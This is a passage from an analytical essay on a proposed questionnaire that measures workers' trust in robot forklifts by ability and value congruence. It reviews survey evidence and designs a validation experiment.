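The two robots have the same value congruence score, just above the midpoint of 4, even though their problems are opposite. Based on this score, the manager would have no reason to treat them differently. If an engineer corrected the first robot's priorities and its ratings on VC4 and VC5 rose from 2 to 6, its average would rise by only 1.6 points, to 5.8.

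Adding the ability score could make the diagnosis worse. Suppose workers rate the erratic robot 6 on the first four ability items and 2 on reliability. Its ability score is then 5.2 and its value congruence score is 4.2, so the manager would conclude that the robot's priorities are the main problem, even though workers gave it a 6 on both VC4 and VC5. This happens because two value congruence items are about dependable behaviour, but only one ability item is. If the robot had scored 6 on those three items, its ability score would have been 6 and its value congruence score 5.8. Erratic behaviour therefore lowers the ability score by 0.8 points and the value congruence score by 1.6.

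Researchers can avoid this without changing the questionnaire by averaging VC4 and VC5 as the measure of value congruence, reporting VC1 and VC2 alongside the reliability item, and reporting fairness separately. But two items are few for a subscale, and these two nearly repeat each other. They would probably correlate strongly, and so look like a good measure, while covering only part of Prahl's definition. It also includes which limits are absolute, and neither item mentions limits. A third item could ask whether the driver and the worker would refuse to break the same rules.

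### When an error looks like a priority

Better items would still measure only what workers believe, and workers can be wrong about why a robot did something. In the example with two plans, two robots choose plan A (40 seconds, 3 risk points) over the worker's preferred plan B (60 seconds, 1 risk point). One robot counts each risk point as only 5 seconds. The other counts it as 15 seconds, as the worker does, but misreads plan A's risk as 1 point, perhaps because it can't see a person behind a pallet.

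A worker who sees only this choice might give both robots a 2 on VC4 and VC5, and the manager might then ask an engineer to make both robots weigh risk more heavily. That would work for the first robot but not the second, which estimates that both plans carry 1 risk point. Any weight would add the same amount to both plans' totals, so the second robot would still choose plan A, which is 20 seconds faster.

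More varied choices would reveal the difference. In the table, the first number in brackets is the robot's calculated cost of the chosen plan, and the second is the cost of the other plan.

| Situation | Robot with a different weight | Robot that misreads the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B takes 60 seconds | A (55 against 65) | A (55 against 75) |
| Plan B takes only 45 seconds | B (50 against 55) | A (55 against 60) |
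| Plan B takes 60 seconds, but the person stands in plain view | A (55 against 65) | B (75 against 85) |

When the safer plan takes only 5 seconds longer, the robot with different priorities chooses it. The robot that shares the worker's priorities chooses plan A, because it sees no safety benefit in the other plan. On this evidence alone, the robot with the right priorities looks more reckless. In the third situation, however, it can see the person and chooses the safer plan. Both extra situations are useful. A robot that counted a risk point as just 1 second would also choose plan A in the second situation (43 against 46), but it would still choose A with the person in plain view.

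Few workers will see such a convenient series of choices, and fewer will know the times and risks involved. The manager could arrange a demonstration, or have the forklift display its risk estimate with its chosen plan. The estimate matters more than a general explanation. If the second robot announced that it puts safety first and had chosen a safe route, it would be describing its calculation accurately, but the worker might think it was lying. If it displayed "risk: 1" while she could see someone behind the pallet, she would know that its sensors had failed. Prahl raises the related question of whether fluent but opaque explanations from robots that use language models reassure people or make them more sceptical.

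More specific ability items would also help. When Gurney and colleagues adapted Mayer and Davis's questionnaire for a scouting robot, they added items on whether its camera, microphone and other sensors gave accurate readings, and on whether it was "aware of its own limitations". A warehouse version could ask whether the forklift notices people in its path. If a worker strongly disagreed, the manager would have reason to check the sensors before anyone changed the weights.

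### Whether the scores would predict acceptance

Prahl collected no data for the paper and describes the ten items as suggestions. As of early December 2026, no published studies appear to use or test them. Song and Hu (2026) make a similar proposal in *The dynamics of human trust in AI*. They divide trust in AI into instrumental trust and value trust and base a questionnaire on the two. Their proposal shows that the division appeals to other researchers, but it provides no evidence about Prahl's items.

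Surveys of related beliefs offer some indirect evidence. In *On the Role of Beliefs and Trust*, Kraus, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked 400 online panelists about service robots in general, then showed them a sketch of an assistance robot that would carry and store things in a home or a supermarket. *Mortal vs. Machine* cites this study as showing that trust is the "pivotal mediator" between beliefs about a robot and the intention to adopt it. For example, people who think a robot is competent trust it more, and are therefore more likely to want to use it.

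When the researchers analysed seven beliefs together, however, reliability and competence predicted trust in the assistance robot (standardised coefficients of 0.26 and 0.16) but not the intention to use it (0.04 and −0.02). The best predictor of intention was performance expectancy, the belief that using the robot would be useful (0.68). Perceived usefulness is different from ability, although Prahl treats it as an earlier name for ability. An office worker, for example, may think the forklift drives superbly but have no use for it.

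Kraus and colleagues point out that usefulness is hard to separate from acceptance, since a reasonable person is unlikely to plan to use something useless. They therefore tried a model without usefulness or reliability. In that model, competence predicted trust at 0.39 and trust predicted intention at 0.75, which fits Prahl's reading much better. But when they also allowed beliefs to affect intention directly, the link between trust and intention fell to 0.36. Social influence, or whether people who matter to the respondent think she should use the robot, had a direct link to intention of 0.30. MvM has no item about what colleagues think, so workers may each rate a forklift highly on the scale but seldom use it because the rest of the shift dislikes it.

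By design, the study measured only trust beliefs related to ability, so it can't test the other half of MvM. Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023), in *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, did include integrity, the belief that became value congruence in MvM. They showed 239 people a picture and description of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and asked about its ability, benevolence and integrity. In their final model, people who thought social robots competent were more likely to want to use Pepper, partly through each of the three beliefs and then trust. The indirect effect through ability and then trust was 0.11, compared with 0.08 each for benevolence and integrity.

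These figures give little support to Prahl's claim that ability and value congruence are "most predictive of robot reliance". Benevolence was as predictive as integrity. In an earlier step, which looked only at trust, benevolence did slightly better, and the result for integrity just missed statistical significance. Still, integrity is only a rough substitute for value congruence, and people may judge the benevolence of a robot with a face differently from that of a forklift.

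A later survey compared more predictors at once. For *Astro, I'm Home!*, Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026) placed Astro, a wheeled home robot, in a house for two months and filmed it doing its tasks, including the difficulties people would have with it. After watching the film, 198 people answered questions on 14 possible predictors of their intention to use the robot. The researchers used lasso regression, which shrinks the coefficients of predictors that add little, often to zero. Usability (0.15) and trust (0.14) had the largest coefficients, while integrity had a coefficient of 0.03 and ability and benevolence had coefficients of zero.

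Ability may still matter. If people want to use an able robot because they trust it, ability doesn't improve the prediction once the model includes trust. The survey also measured competence, which overlaps with ability, and lasso tends to keep one of two similar predictors and discard the other. A second analysis used a method that shrinks coefficients without removing them. In that analysis, the coefficients for ability (0.07) and integrity (0.06) were close to the one for trust (0.08), while the one for benevolence was 0.01. This result fits MvM better than the Pepper result does.

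All three surveys measured stated intentions rather than actual reliance, and none included a question about whether the robot's priorities matched the respondent's. The evidence that such a match matters comes mainly from experiments such as Bhat and Shi's, in which students intended to rely more on an adviser that adopted their priorities, but only when the alternative advisers used weights that fit those priorities poorly.

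Prahl also recommends using MvM before a robot is in service, when nobody can observe reliance yet. Items AB4 and AB5 cover success and reliability, but workers have no track record to judge at that stage, so they may fall back on their opinion of robots in general. In the survey by Kraus and colleagues, trust in service robots as a category predicted trust in the sketched robot at 0.74. If scores are low before delivery, the manager may therefore learn little about the particular forklift they have ordered.

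### A study that could prove the scale wrong

To validate MvM, researchers would need to vary a driver's performance and priorities separately, for both human and robot drivers. In virtual reality, participants could load pallets beside a forklift. They would first choose between pairs of plans, so researchers could estimate how many seconds each participant thinks a risk point is worth. Each participant would then work with one driver. Half would believe the driver was a person, and half would believe it was a robot. Both groups would see the same recorded driving, which would avoid the differences between individual teammates that complicated Guo's experiment in Delft.

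Half of the drivers would perform well and half would stall or drop pallets unpredictably. Separately, half would weigh risk as heavily as the participant does, and the rest would weigh it either a third as much or three times as much. Including overly cautious drivers is important because if every mismatched driver were reckless, low ratings might reflect fear rather than disagreement.

Participants should be paid only for pallets that arrive intact, regardless of time or risk. If a driver with mismatched priorities also cost them money, the mismatch would count as poor performance, and the experiment could not separate the effect of priorities from that of performance. Participants would need another reason to care about the trade-off between time and risk, such as having to wait longer and seeing a forklift pass close to their feet.

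Before each job, participants would choose between handing it to the driver and doing it themselves, and their choices would be a record of reliance. Prahl suggests similar measures, including manual overrides, bets and the time people take to intervene. Heron and Lau note that trust can change from moment to moment during the work in ways their measures may miss, so a running record is useful. At the end, before learning their pay, participants would answer the ten MvM items, two items on benevolence and a few on usefulness. Each item would include the response options that Chita-Tegmark and colleagues recommend for items that don't apply.

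| Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Poor performance mainly lowers ability ratings, and mismatched weights mainly lower VC4 and VC5 | Either change lowers both by similar amounts, so the scores can't identify the problem |
| VC1 and VC2 fall more with erratic performance than with mismatched weights | They fall mainly with mismatched weights, so averaging all five value congruence items is reasonable after all |
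| VC4 and VC5 fall whether the driver is too hasty or too cautious | They fall only for hasty drivers, so they measure perceived danger |
| VC4 and VC5 help to predict handovers, after accounting for ability and usefulness | They add nothing, so value congruence is no guide to reliance here |
| Benevolence adds nothing further | It improves the prediction, so MvM leaves out something that matters |
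| The items work the same way for human and robot drivers | Loadings or intercepts differ, so average scores aren't comparable |

The experiment would have to be much larger than most in this field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two equal groups, researchers need about 130 people. For the same chance of detecting that mismatched weights lower the robot's score by half a standard deviation more than the human's, they need about 500, whereas Guo had 40. A study of this size could recruit people who do the job, since You and Robert recruited 347 and 422 warehouse workers for two experiments on differences between workers and their human or robot colleagues, including differences in work style.

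A second experiment could use the two robots that both choose plan A to test whether people can tell if a robot's choice comes from an error or from its priorities. One group of participants would see only that choice, a second would see all three situations in the table, and a third would see the choice along with the robot's estimate of the risk. The first group could not distinguish the robots. The second and third groups should rate the robot that misreads the risk lower on ability and the other robot lower on VC4 and VC5. If those two groups rate both robots alike, a manager would learn more about a forklift's priorities from its software logs than from any questionnaire.
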